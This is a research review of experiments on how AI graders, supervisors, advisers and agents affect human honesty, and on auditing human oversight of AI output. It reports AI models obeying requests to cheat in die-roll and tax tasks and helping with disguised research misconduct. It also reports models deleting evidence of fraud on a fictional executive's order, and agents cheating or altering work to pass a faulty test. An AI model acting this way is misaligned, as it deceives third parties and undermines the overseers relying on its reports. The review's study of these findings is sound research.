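The researchers' website recorded whether participants pasted any text into a caption. They pasted text into 20.1% of the captions for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those for the human. Pasting is an imperfect measure of outside help, because people can retype an AI's answer or paste text they drafted themselves in another program.

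Twenty-six participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they produced about three quarters of all the captions with pasted text. Random assignment could easily have put more of them in one group. Allowing for this, the gap has a margin of error of about nine points, so the true difference could be very small or nearly twice the observed one.

At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. They then offered a dollar to anyone who correctly predicted whether detection software would flag any of their captions as AI-written. This gave people who had used AI a reason to admit it, since they would normally expect the software to flag them. Twenty-nine people predicted that the software would flag at least one of their captions.

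Answers to the paid question identified 13 of the 26 heaviest pasters and 13 people who had never pasted anything. But the question measures what people expect from the detector, and someone who wrote every word might still fear a false alarm. One participant had asked ChatGPT only what an umbrella was doing in a photograph of a cupcake, and someone who used it that lightly could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

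The extra outside help doesn't explain the lower quality. The students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, so more pasting should have raised the average grade of the group writing for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also preferred the captions written for the human, both among captions with pasted text and among those without it, but the students' grades no longer differed significantly in these comparisons, which didn't adjust for length.

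Nobody broke a rule by using these tools. The instructions didn't forbid outside help, the website allowed pasting, and the researchers wrote in the final survey that they had no problem with tools like ChatGPT. The increase in pasting is therefore not evidence of more cheating. But participants read that statement only after they had finished writing, so some may have thought they were doing something improper. Even after reading it, only 13 people admitted using AI when they were offered no money for admitting it.

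People may have used fewer tools with a human grader because they worried about what the grader would think. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see that they were using them, and performed worse as a result. Their concern was justified, because when workers acted as evaluators, their penalty for following three additional AI recommendations was slightly larger than their penalty for one wrong answer.

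A human grader can therefore discourage useful help from AI as well as laziness. If an employer wants people to use AI well, a human grader who disapproves of it may do more harm than a machine grader that people don't expect to care.

### Following a rule that ChatGPT chose

An AI can also set the rules before people start a task. Suri and colleagues used a simple game called the coins task to test whether people obey a rule less when an AI chose it.

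1. The participant sees 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, and a minus sign. One coin disappears every second.
2. The participant can press a stop button at any time and keep the remaining coins.
3. A rule on the screen tells the participant to press the button only after the minus sign has changed to a plus.
4. The sign changes after 12 seconds, but participants don't know in advance how long it will take.

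Someone who stops immediately keeps two dollars, while someone who obeys keeps at most 80 cents. Breaking the rule carries no penalty and harms nobody. It doesn't save time either, because everyone has to wait the full 20 seconds. The researchers paid participants for only one of the study's four parts, drawn at random, so obeying cost about 30 cents on average.

One group of participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other group read that another user of the same research website had chosen it. Both statements had some basis, because 28% of 291 users had said in an earlier survey that they would impose the rule, and ChatGPT had chosen to impose it in 45 of 100 separate chats.

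People obeyed ChatGPT's rule about as often as the human's. Of the 487 people given ChatGPT's rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% of the 490 given the human's. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so the study could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one.

To explain why so many people obeyed, Suri and colleagues used CRISP, a framework that Gächter and colleagues developed. It explains conformity with a rule (C) by four motives:

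- respect for the rule itself (R)
- incentives, such as costs and penalties (I)
- social expectations, meaning beliefs about what others do and approve of (S)
- social preferences, meaning concern for how others are affected (P)

In the coins task, only respect for the rule and social expectations give people a reason to obey.

Suri and colleagues asked whether people would obey if various shares of other participants disapproved of breaking the rule. About 35% would obey ChatGPT's rule whatever others thought, and 37% would obey the human's. These shares are the study's best measure of respect for the rule itself. Others changed their answer as disapproval grew. When at most a fifth of people disapproved, 44% would obey, whether the rule came from ChatGPT or the human. When more than four fifths disapproved, 74% would obey ChatGPT's rule and 80% the human's, a difference that is not significant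 after correction for multiple tests.

Participants also rated how close they felt to the rule-setter by moving two circles together on an 11-point scale. They felt closer to another user (5.7 on average) than to ChatGPT (3.9). For each additional point of closeness to either rule-setter, they were about two percentage points more likely to say they would obey at a given level of disapproval.

Closeness didn't significantly predict whether people had actually obeyed in the coins task. Closeness may not cause obedience, since people who generally feel close to others may also care more about what others think. If it does, the effect is small, because the difference in closeness between ChatGPT and the human would lower these conditional answers by three or four points.

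### When the AI is also a supervisor

In the coins task, the rule came from either ChatGPT or another user, and neither was told who obeyed it, so participants had no reason to worry about what either would think of them. Supervisors usually judge the results as well as give instructions, and people seem to respond less to an AI supervisor.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, report six experiments in which 1,642 people imagined getting moral advice from a supervisor. They followed the advice less when the supervisor was an AI, apparently because they worried less about its judgment. An earlier version, *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (2024), describes the details. In the first experiment, employees planned how many weekend hours a year to volunteer, got a recommendation of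 416 hours and then made a final choice. The researchers measured compliance as

(final choice − first choice) / (recommendation − first choice).

A score of 1 means someone followed the advice exactly, and 0 means they ignored it. The average score was 0.67 with the human supervisor and 0.34 with the AI (p = .047).

This measure is sensitive to extreme answers. Someone who first chose 400 hours and then cut that to 300 would score −6.25, which alone would lower the average of the 87 people in the AI group by about 0.08. A second experiment asked people how far they would walk for charity and found a smaller gap (0.64 against 0.45, p = .018). Both experiments measured only what people said they would do.

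People also seem less willing to do wrong for an AI. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* reports four experiments in which 1,701 people followed unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less than those from a human one. An AI supervisor's weaker influence can therefore make people less likely to follow bad instructions as well as good ones.

These findings are compatible with the coins task if whether a person or an AI sets a rule matters mainly when the rule-setter also judges people, or when the instruction raises a moral question. People may then obey an AI's ordinary rule as readily as a person's, since they can do so without guessing what the AI rewards, but tailor their work and self-descriptions to what they think an AI evaluator rewards.

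No experiment has yet combined rule-setting with AI evaluation, as a school does when it forbids outside help on essays and has an AI grade them. The coins task suggests that students would respect the ban about equally whether an AI or a teacher wrote it, but the caption experiment suggests that an AI grader might make them more willing to break it.

Researchers could test this by repeating the caption experiment with a clear ban on outside tools, so that pasting text from an AI would be cheating. They would separately vary who wrote the ban and who grades the captions. If 10% of people pasted AI text with a human grader and 20% did with an AI grader, the experiment would need about 200 people for each type of grader to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

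## AI assistants that advise or act for the user

An AI assistant works for the user, while a monitor or evaluator usually works for someone else. An assistant can affect honesty in more ways than by making people feel watched. The employee in the taxi example might ask it for advice and read that everyone pads their expenses. She might have it file the false claim for her. Or she might tell the same lie she would have told without it, but feel less responsible because software took part. Experiments have studied advice and delegation separately.

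### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 367 people to write short texts advising someone else on what to report in a die-roll task. The researchers offered some writers a bonus if a reader reported honestly, and others a bonus if a reader reported a 6. They then trained GPT-J, a small language model, on these texts to generate both kinds of advice.

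Another 1,817 people rolled a die in private and could earn up to three pounds by reporting a 6. One group read no advice, and everyone else read a single text first. Half of the readers learned whether a person or an AI had written it, while the other half learned only that the two were equally likely. The table shows the results for this second half, and its last column uses the formula from the Zurich experiment.

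| Advice | Average report | Reported a 6 | Estimated share of other rolls reported as a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% | 5% |
| Honest, written by AI | 4.01 | 21.9% | 6% |
| Honest, written by a person | 3.93 | 19.3% | 3% |
| Dishonest, written by AI | 4.60 | 32.4% | 19% |
| Dishonest, written by a person | 4.59 | 38.9% | 27% |

People took about 20% of the possible gains from lying when they had no advice, and 44% after reading dishonest advice from the AI. The advice raised the average report by only 15%, but this understates the change because honest reports would already average 3.5.

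Knowing that an AI wrote the advice made no difference. Readers who knew reported 4.62 on average. Readers who weren't told could not distinguish the AI's texts from the human ones, guessing correctly 49.9% of the time. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves may be useful for other reasons, but it probably won't protect people from bad advice.

The evidence that honest advice fails is weaker. On average, people who read no advice reported only 0.49 more than honest reporting would produce, so honest advice had little lying to remove. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the advice removed more than four fifths of the lying. Together, the four groups that read honest advice averaged about 3.97, with a margin of error of about 0.23 on the difference from no advice. Honest advice could therefore have cut lying by half or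 had no effect.

*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment by the same team, with 1,572 people and a weaker model, GPT-2. In that version, participants worked in pairs. The first person rolled a die and reported a number, then the second did the same. Both earned money only if their reports matched, and higher matches paid more, so a lie could also help a partner. The first person's reports averaged 4.22 with either no advice or honest AI advice, and 4.99 with dishonest AI advice.

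In the later experiment, readers of dishonest advice considered lying more justifiable than readers of honest advice did (41 against 28 out of 100) and more common (76 against 67), and people with these beliefs reported higher numbers. The experiment did not show that sharing the blame with an adviser makes lying easier. Participants divided responsibility for their report on a scale from 0 (all theirs) to 100 (all the adviser's), and their answers did not predict how high they reported. They gave almost the same answer for an AI adviser (28) as for a human one (27).

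Dishonest advice may therefore work mainly by making a lie seem acceptable. But participants answered these questions after reporting, so some may have been excusing a lie they had already told.

### Handing the report to a machine

An assistant can lie for the user, who then doesn't have to report anything false personally. Nils Köbis and seven colleagues ran 13 experiments on this for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 Americans saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting only 6s earned 60.

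One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it, and told it what to do in one of three ways:

- **Rules:** they specified which number to report for each possible roll.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three sets of examples, which showed honest reports, some overstated reports or only 6s.
- **A goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

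In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they were given, and their results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

| Who or what reported | Honest | 95% confidence interval, first experiment | 95% confidence interval, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% | 90% to 98% | 93% to 99% |
| A program following rules | about 75% | 67% to 81% | 67% to 84% |
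| A program trained on chosen examples | about 50% | 43% to 60% | 37% to 58% |
| A program given a goal | 12% to 16% | 8% to 19% | 10% to 25% |

The differences are large, but the methods also offered different numbers of ways to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random settings would have been honest 14% of the time, about the rate the researchers found. Random choices among the three training sets would have been honest 33% of the time. People didn't necessarily choose at random, but someone who dislikes extremes and picks a middle setting would count as a partial cheater on the dial. The dial's wording matters less, because results were similar when the labels described only how much to prioritize profit.

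The people who reported for themselves were also unusually honest, probably because the rolls appeared on a screen. Delegation might increase cheating less when people roll the die in private and more of them lie when reporting for themselves.

### Why vaguer instructions allow more cheating

Someone who writes a rule to report a 1 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can let the program work out which rolls to change and tell herself that she only asked for a good result. The researchers call this plausible deniability. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat*, one of them, Zoe Rahwan, describes delegation as "a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability".

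In the taxi example, the employee would have lost the equivalent of 45 dollars by lying to the clerk, including 15 in self-respect. Suppose an assistant now sends her claims to the clerk. If she has to tell it to invent a taxi ride, she still loses 45 dollars, which is more than the 40 she would gain. But if she asks it to get back as much money as possible, she might lose only 5 dollars in self-respect. Her total loss would then be 35 dollars, so she lets the assistant make the false claim.

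Two results are hard to explain this way. The people who wrote rules had to state the lie exactly, yet they cheated more than those who reported for themselves. The researchers did not expect this. Perhaps writing a rule once, before seeing any rolls, feels less dishonest than misreporting a number that is on the screen.

The other result comes from a third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and an AI. Such instructions can be as vague as a dial setting. Scientific American reports that one participant told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Yet by the writers' own account, only 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating, so some writers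 may have hinted at cheating without admitting it.

Vagueness alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the dial results. People may be more willing to choose a dishonest option that a designer offers them than to write a dishonest request themselves. If so, a tax program with a slider for maximizing refunds could encourage more cheating than one with a chat box.

### What human and machine agents did

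The researchers then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and paid the people to follow them. Both the people and GPT-4 nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4 usually obeyed, but about half of the people refused, even though refusing cost them money. The pattern was the same when people received the instructions written for machines and GPT-4 received those written for humans.

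A further study used a tax-reporting task instead of die rolls. Participants earned income by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare it and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. They kept all undeclared income. People who wrote instructions intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income, on average, and a human to declare 85.0%. This difference is small but statistically significant, whereas the die-roll study found no significant difference between requests to machines and to humans.

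Across both tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. Four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) together obeyed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. This difference could lead to more cheating through machines even if people ask machines and humans for the same things. In the die-roll study, 55 people asked the AI for full cheating. Agents would carry out 22 of those requests if they obeyed 40%, and about 52 if they obeyed 95%.

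The researchers also tested whether a short warning would stop the models from obeying. They tried three wordings:

- A general warning that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity.
- A specific warning that misreporting the die roll is dishonest.
- A prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances".

The researchers placed each warning either in the system prompt, where a developer sets a model's general instructions, or at the end of the user's message. The prohibition in the user's message worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only version that stopped GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from cheating most of the time, while all six versions worked well with GPT-4. In the tax task, all the warnings in the user's message usually worked, except with Llama.

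That is inconvenient for developers, who would prefer one general warning in the system prompt. They can't foresee every task in which a user might want to cheat, and a prohibition on misreporting dice rolls doesn't cover expense claims. However, these models are now about two years old or more, so their rates of obedience are not a reliable guide to current assistants.

### Tests on newer models

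No one seems to have repeated the die-roll and tax tasks with the models of 2026, but a related test suggests that system prompts can now work much better. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,080 requests for help with research misconduct. The models refused 58% of them. The refusal rate rose to 86% when the system prompt listed ten principles of responsible research and told the models not to help break them, and to 87% when the prompt told them to first state whether the request would involve misconduct. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 2% to 4% with the first prompt and 6% with the second.

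The results are only loosely comparable with those of the earlier study. The list of principles came with an explicit prohibition, so it was stronger than a general reminder about integrity, and a request to fake research may trigger a model's safeguards more readily than one to overstate a die roll. Some models also remained easy to misuse. Llama 4 Maverick refused only 31% of the most disguised requests, even when it had to assess each one first.

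Without extra instructions, the models refused 85% of the most open requests for misconduct but only 33% of the most disguised. An example of a disguised request is to shorten a methods section by leaving out that some of the data were synthetic. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked directly whether fulfilling the most disguised requests would be misconduct, the models answered yes 91% of the time. They also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate requests, so part of that high rate may come from a general tendency to label requests as misconduct.

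An indirect request may therefore make cheating easier, because the user feels less guilty and the assistant is less likely to refuse. But when the researchers rewrote 32 instructions as questions about whether the action was acceptable, refusals rose from 52% to 88%. Users can often find out whether something is dishonest by asking, but they may get no warning if they just tell the assistant to do it.

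Models also treat some kinds of wrongdoing as much more serious than others, so a model that refuses to cover up violence may still help with a false expense claim. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) had 16 models monitor messages at a fictional bank. The chief executive then ordered them to delete messages from an employee who had found fraud and was lying injured in the basement. Twelve models obeyed in at least half of their ten runs, and the other four never obeyed. One of those four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had obeyed 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task.

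Assistants can also cheat when the user has asked only for a result. *CheatBench* (2026) found that AI agents cheat less when told not to, but still cheat sometimes. On matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than the older GPT-5. A user who gives a current agent a vague goal may therefore get a dishonest result without wanting one.

If an agent explains how it got a result, a user who keeps that result can no longer deny knowing. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a set of coding tasks in which the model Kimi K3 broke the specification in 83 of 120 runs to make a faulty test pass. In 70 of those 83 runs, it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test.

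### Can an objection change the user?

All these tests measured what the machine did, but a user can still be dishonest after a machine refuses. The employee could rephrase her request, try another assistant or type the false claim herself. The tests of warnings on the older models used instructions people had already written, and the tests on newer models used prepared scenarios, so nobody had a chance to reconsider after a refusal.

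*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly distinguishes between limiting what people can do and changing what they want. In its model, AI that limits people's actions can increase cooperation at first but later make cooperative preferences rarer, because it changes which preferences are advantageous. This prediction concerns whole populations over time, and no experiment has tested it on users of AI assistants.

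In experiments, advice has mostly failed to make people more honest. Advice to be honest had no visible effect in either of the experiments by Leib and colleagues. In three studies, de Visser, Tossell and colleagues had a robot give people moral advice just before they had a chance to cheat. The advice emphasized rules, the kind of person one should be, or the duties that come with one's role. They did not find that the robot's advice made people more honest.

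Ethical reminders may fail to reduce cheating whether or not they come from a machine. Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, tested simple prompts to think about ethics on 551 people online, without any AI, and found no effect on cheating. Most people already know that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, so they learn nothing new from a reminder. Dishonest advice gives them a reason they may not have had to think the lie is acceptable.

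Petisca's robot is more promising, because its comments on suspicious scores did seem to reduce cheating. Unlike general advice given before the task, the comments were about what each player had just done and came while the player could still behave differently. But they may have reduced cheating simply by making players feel more closely watched.

An assistant could make a similar objection by spelling out what a vague request would involve. If the employee asked it to get back as much money as possible, it could reply that this would mean claiming for a taxi ride that never happened, and ask whether to go ahead. She would then have to approve the lie explicitly, which should make it somewhat harder for her to lie and keep her self-respect. The results with written rules suggest that this wouldn't stop everyone, since about a quarter of people cheated even when they had to specify every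 false report.

Nobody has published a direct test of such an assistant. Researchers could adapt the experiment with the dial so that the program silently carries out the request for one group, describes the false reports and asks for approval for a second, and refuses for a third. Everyone could still report the rolls themselves, and the researchers would count all final reports, whether the person or the program made them. Refusing would then show no benefit if people just lied on their own instead. If describing the lie raised honesty from 15% to 25%, detecting the change would take about 250 people in each group.

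Longer conversations might have more effect than a single remark. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with 53 people for stricter or more lenient moral judgments, and followed up with them two weeks later. The study measured judgments rather than cheating, and people often break rules they endorse. Even if such conversations do change conduct, they might loosen people's standards as well as tighten them.

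## Oversight that depends on people being candid around AI

An insurer that uses AI to draft claim decisions may ask an employee to read each draft and tick a box confirming that she checked it. If she ticks the box without reading, the insurer's records show human oversight that never took place. Such oversight depends on candour, meaning honest reporting and a willingness to disclose awkward facts. An AI's presence can change both, so an organization that adds AI to a process may also change how much it can trust its human checks.

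### Where oversight relies on people's word

Developers train many AI models on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, raters compare two answers from a model, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. People also train recommendation systems just by using them, and some do so on purpose. Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, said she swipes quickly past some videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

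The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on publishers to be honest about human review. They must label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A publisher could therefore avoid the label by falsely claiming that someone had reviewed the text.

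The Act also relies on staff to report problems. From December 2027, an organization that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk AI system must immediately tell the system's supplier. Managers may never learn of the incident if the employee who saw it keeps quiet.

Declarations of AI use have a similar weakness. In the caption experiment, more people gave answers suggesting AI use when they were paid for accuracy than when they weren't. AI systems also conduct research interviews and telephone surveys, and an employer could use the same technology to ask staff about misconduct.

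An auditor may be able to check a reviewer's claim to have read a file. It is harder to notice when people change their ratings for an AI, because there is no correct rating to compare them with.

### Playing a game that trains an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested whether people act differently when they know an AI will learn from their choices. They ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants played the ultimatum game as the responder, who accepts or rejects a proposed split of ten dollars. If they rejected it, both players got nothing. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to propose splits.

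*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 110 people trained an AI and 103 did not. Each played 24 rounds and received offers of one to six dollars, half from a human proposer and half from an AI. The training group saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI would learn from the round. They also expected to face this AI in a later session with larger bonuses.

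Both groups accepted offers of four dollars or more about equally often, but the training group rejected more offers of three dollars or less (p = .01). That difference is about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the published test. Whether the proposer was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting low offers. They received 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so someone who rejected all 12 low offers lost about five cents on average. The university's press release puts the cost at "a few bucks", which is accurate only for the amounts shown on the screen. In the later session, the bonus rose to 15%. An AI that had learned to offer five dollars instead of two would then add 45 cents to a participant's bonus, so rejecting low offers could have earned participants more than it cost them.

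The second experiment removed that motive for some people. In it, 127 participants trained an AI they would face themselves, 107 trained one that only other participants would face, and 101 did not train an AI. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the group that did no training, by about 0.62 and 0.69 standard deviations. The difference between the two training groups was not significant, but its margin of error is about 0.26 standard deviations, so self-interest could still have had a modest effect. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version in which nobody in the study would face the AI, with similar results.

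The webcam icon could have made people feel watched, as a picture of eyes might. But people still rejected more low offers in a later experiment without the icon, according to Government Technology, so the icon doesn't explain the result. The experiment still can't rule out a more general feeling of being watched, because anyone who knows that an AI is learning from their choices also knows that someone is recording them.

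The change also outlasted the training. Participants returned two or three days later and played again after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one still rejected more low offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit, although the first session took only about five minutes. People may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or doubted that the training had stopped.

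### What the AI learns from these choices

To see how such choices could affect an AI, suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of people ordinarily accept $3 out of $10 and 90% accept $4. An AI designed to maximize the proposer's earnings would offer $3, because that earns an average of $5.60 (0.8 × $7), while offering $4 earns $5.40 (0.9 × $6). Now suppose that only 60% accept $3 when they know they are training the AI. The average earnings from that offer fall to $4.20, so the AI offers $4 instead. People have taught it to make fairer offers, but it now underestimates by 20 percentage points how many people would ordinarily accept $3.

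Feedback of this kind may record what people want a machine to learn instead of how they ordinarily act. Whether that is a problem depends on the AI's purpose. Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car trained by people who drive unusually carefully. If the car learned to stop at every yellow light in a city where other drivers often run them, it could cause accidents. For an AI that gives advice, developers might prefer to know what people think it should do.

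People sometimes teach a machine to be unfair. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours.

It is also unclear whether the people playing the ultimatum game were deliberately teaching the AI. The researchers didn't ask about the participants' motives, and Wouter Kool, one of them, suggested that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

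A follow-up supports Kool's suggestion. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants' responses to offers trained an AI that would respond to their own offers in a later session. Participants who wanted to earn the most should have accepted low offers, both to take the money and to teach the AI to accept them too. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on calculation. If so, mentioning AI training may make people react more strongly to unfairness without making them think carefully about what the AI should learn.

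### One person's share of the data

People in these experiments could easily imagine that their choices mattered. But most people who train commercial AI supply a tiny share of the data, so they may be less careful about what they teach it.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), 127 participants in Germany, mostly students, chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm learned from the choices and then made one more decision, which determined half of the pair's total pay. A participant's own choices made up all of the training data in one group, half in another and 1% in a third.

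People behaved more selfishly when they supplied half or 1% of the AI's training data than when they supplied all of it. The researchers attribute this to a weaker feeling of responsibility rather than to having less influence over their own later pay, because people who supplied all the data for an AI that affected only others behaved about as generously as those whose AI affected their own pay. They reach the same conclusion in the published version of the study (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025).

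The groups had only 29 to 34 people each. Everyone also knew they were training an AI, so the study can't show whether people who supply 1% of the data act differently from people who supply none.

A companion experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found that people became more generous when their choices would affect future participants through an algorithm, but only if they too could be harmed by the algorithm's choices. In the ultimatum game, people changed their behavior even for an AI they would never face. The games themselves may explain the difference, because rejecting a low offer lets people punish unfair treatment as well as teach the AI, while sharing money with a stranger doesn't give them that satisfaction.

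Developers can also influence the feedback they collect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people or rewording a question can shift the preferences they express toward the model of human choice that the learning software assumes. This may make the data easier to learn from, but agreement among trained raters is then weaker evidence of what other people want.

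Asking people to describe their preferences in words may not reveal those preferences more accurately than observing their choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that as few as two choices could predict people's preferences as well as the prompts they had written. Participants often misjudged which method worked better. Developers therefore have good reason to learn from choices, but they should test whether people choose the same way when they don't think they are training an AI.

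### Reviewers who skip the check

Statements about whether someone checked an AI's output are easier to verify. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 reviewers each handle one AI-drafted file and 20% skip the check. Of those who skip it, 70% admit it when a person asks, compared with 50% when an AI asks.

| | A person asks | An AI asks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who skipped the check | 200 | 200 |
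| Those who admit it | 140 | 100 |
| Those who falsely say they checked | 60 | 100 |
| Reported rate of skipping | 14% | 10% |
| True rate of skipping | 20% | 20% |

A manager who replaced the person with the AI would see the reported rate fall from 14% to 10% because reviewers had become less honest, and she might wrongly conclude that they had become more careful.

She could find out by auditing 100 randomly chosen files. On average, 20 of them would be unchecked. With that result, the standard error is √((0.2 × 0.8)/100), or 4 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 8 points and the estimated true rate is between 12% and 28%. The 10% reported to the AI is below that range, so the audit would reveal the underreporting.

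The 14% reported to the person is within the range, so this comparison wouldn't clearly show that reviewers had also lied to the person. The manager would need to audit 200 to 300 files to have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller gap.

She can learn more from the same 100 files by comparing each one with what its reviewer said. About ten files would contradict their reviewers' statements if the reviewers had made them to the AI, and about six if they had made them to the person. Even one clear contradiction shows that a reviewer made a false statement, and the audit would almost certainly find at least one in either case.

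This assumes that the auditor can tell whether a check took place. If the audit missed a quarter of the skipped checks, the estimated rate would be 15%, and the 10% reported to the AI would then fall within the margin of error. The system's records may show how long a file was open, but a reviewer can open a file without reading it. The manager could also plant known errors in some drafts, although even careful reviewers will miss some of them.

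Reviewers might also admit more to an AI than to a person, because skipping a check is embarrassing. But admitting it may also lead to a penalty, and in the coin-toss experiment people lied more to machines than to other people when honesty cost them money. The evidence doesn't show which effect would be stronger. If 80% of those who skipped the check admitted it to the AI, the reported rate would be 16%, and replacing the person with the AI would make the reports more accurate. An audit is useful in either case because it doesn't depend on reviewers' willingness to confess.

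### Evidence for different designs

Organizations can also try to make people more honest in the first place. The table shows how directly the evidence applies to AI.

| Design choice | Closest evidence | Tested with AI or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the checking rules | Fewer people told the biggest possible lie to a machine auditor when they knew its rules | Tested in one small experiment with a simple program |
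| Verify at random | More frequent audits reduced false reports among some call-center workers | Inferred for reviews of AI output |
| Name a human recipient | Students cheated less when reporting to a person than to a machine | Tested for a person who takes the report; inferred for one who later reads what an AI collected |
| Use a plain form instead of a chatbot | People were as honest on a form as with a human in one experiment, but less honest in another | Tested with an older chatbot; results for the form conflict |
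| Offer a choice about monitoring | Most people accepted monitoring, and those who did were more honest | Inferred |
| Keep confidential help apart from enforcement | Soldiers disclosed symptoms more readily to a virtual interviewer than on an official form | Inferred |

Random verification has the strongest case, because it can measure dishonesty even if it doesn't deter anyone. But too much monitoring can reduce effort, as it did in an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval (2008), cited by Almog and colleagues, once monitoring exceeded a certain level.

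A person should also confirm any mismatch before the organization acts on it. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite research in which people quickly lost trust in an algorithm after an error but more readily excused the same mistake by a human. A false accusation by software may therefore do more damage than one by a person.

Random audits can work even when the rules are disclosed. Reviewers can know what counts as a proper check, how auditors select files and what happens after a mismatch, as long as they can't predict which files auditors will choose and audits are frequent enough that skipping a check looks risky.

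Telling people that a human will review their use of AI can make them less willing to follow its advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants earned money only for their performance and could use recommendations from an AI. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people in the control group switched to its recommendation 79% of the time. The rate was 6.9 percentage points lower among those who knew that a member of the research team would review their use of AI. They also performed worse, because they rejected accurate recommendations.

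Those participants couldn't hide their use of AI from the researchers, but an employee could use a chatbot on her phone without telling anyone. Asking staff to declare AI use to a named manager might therefore lead them to avoid a useful tool or hide that they use it. Naming the person who will receive the answers seems to suit questions about whether someone did a required check better than questions about permitted uses of AI.

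A plain form is a reasonable default for routine statements because it costs little and leaves an exact record. It could include questions about which documents the reviewer opened and what she changed, giving an auditor specific claims to verify. The case for specific questions is an inference, because participants in the experiments with forms reported only random draws and coin tosses.

Letting employees choose whether to be monitored can't replace auditing them. An organization should audit those who refuse at the same rate as those who accept, or it will know least about the people most likely to cheat. Employees may also feel that they can't safely refuse, and then their acceptance reveals little about their honesty.

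An audit can show how many reviewers skip the check but not why. Confidential help can uncover the reasons, because reviewers are more likely to explain them to someone who can't discipline them. They might have too little time, or find errors so rarely that reading the drafts seems pointless.

Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems and their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. An AI assistant could offer similar help, but only if managers and investigators couldn't read the conversations, since reviewers would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet.

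### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act gives people a right to notice in several situations and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but these duties start at different times. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The postponed uses include AI in employment and education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

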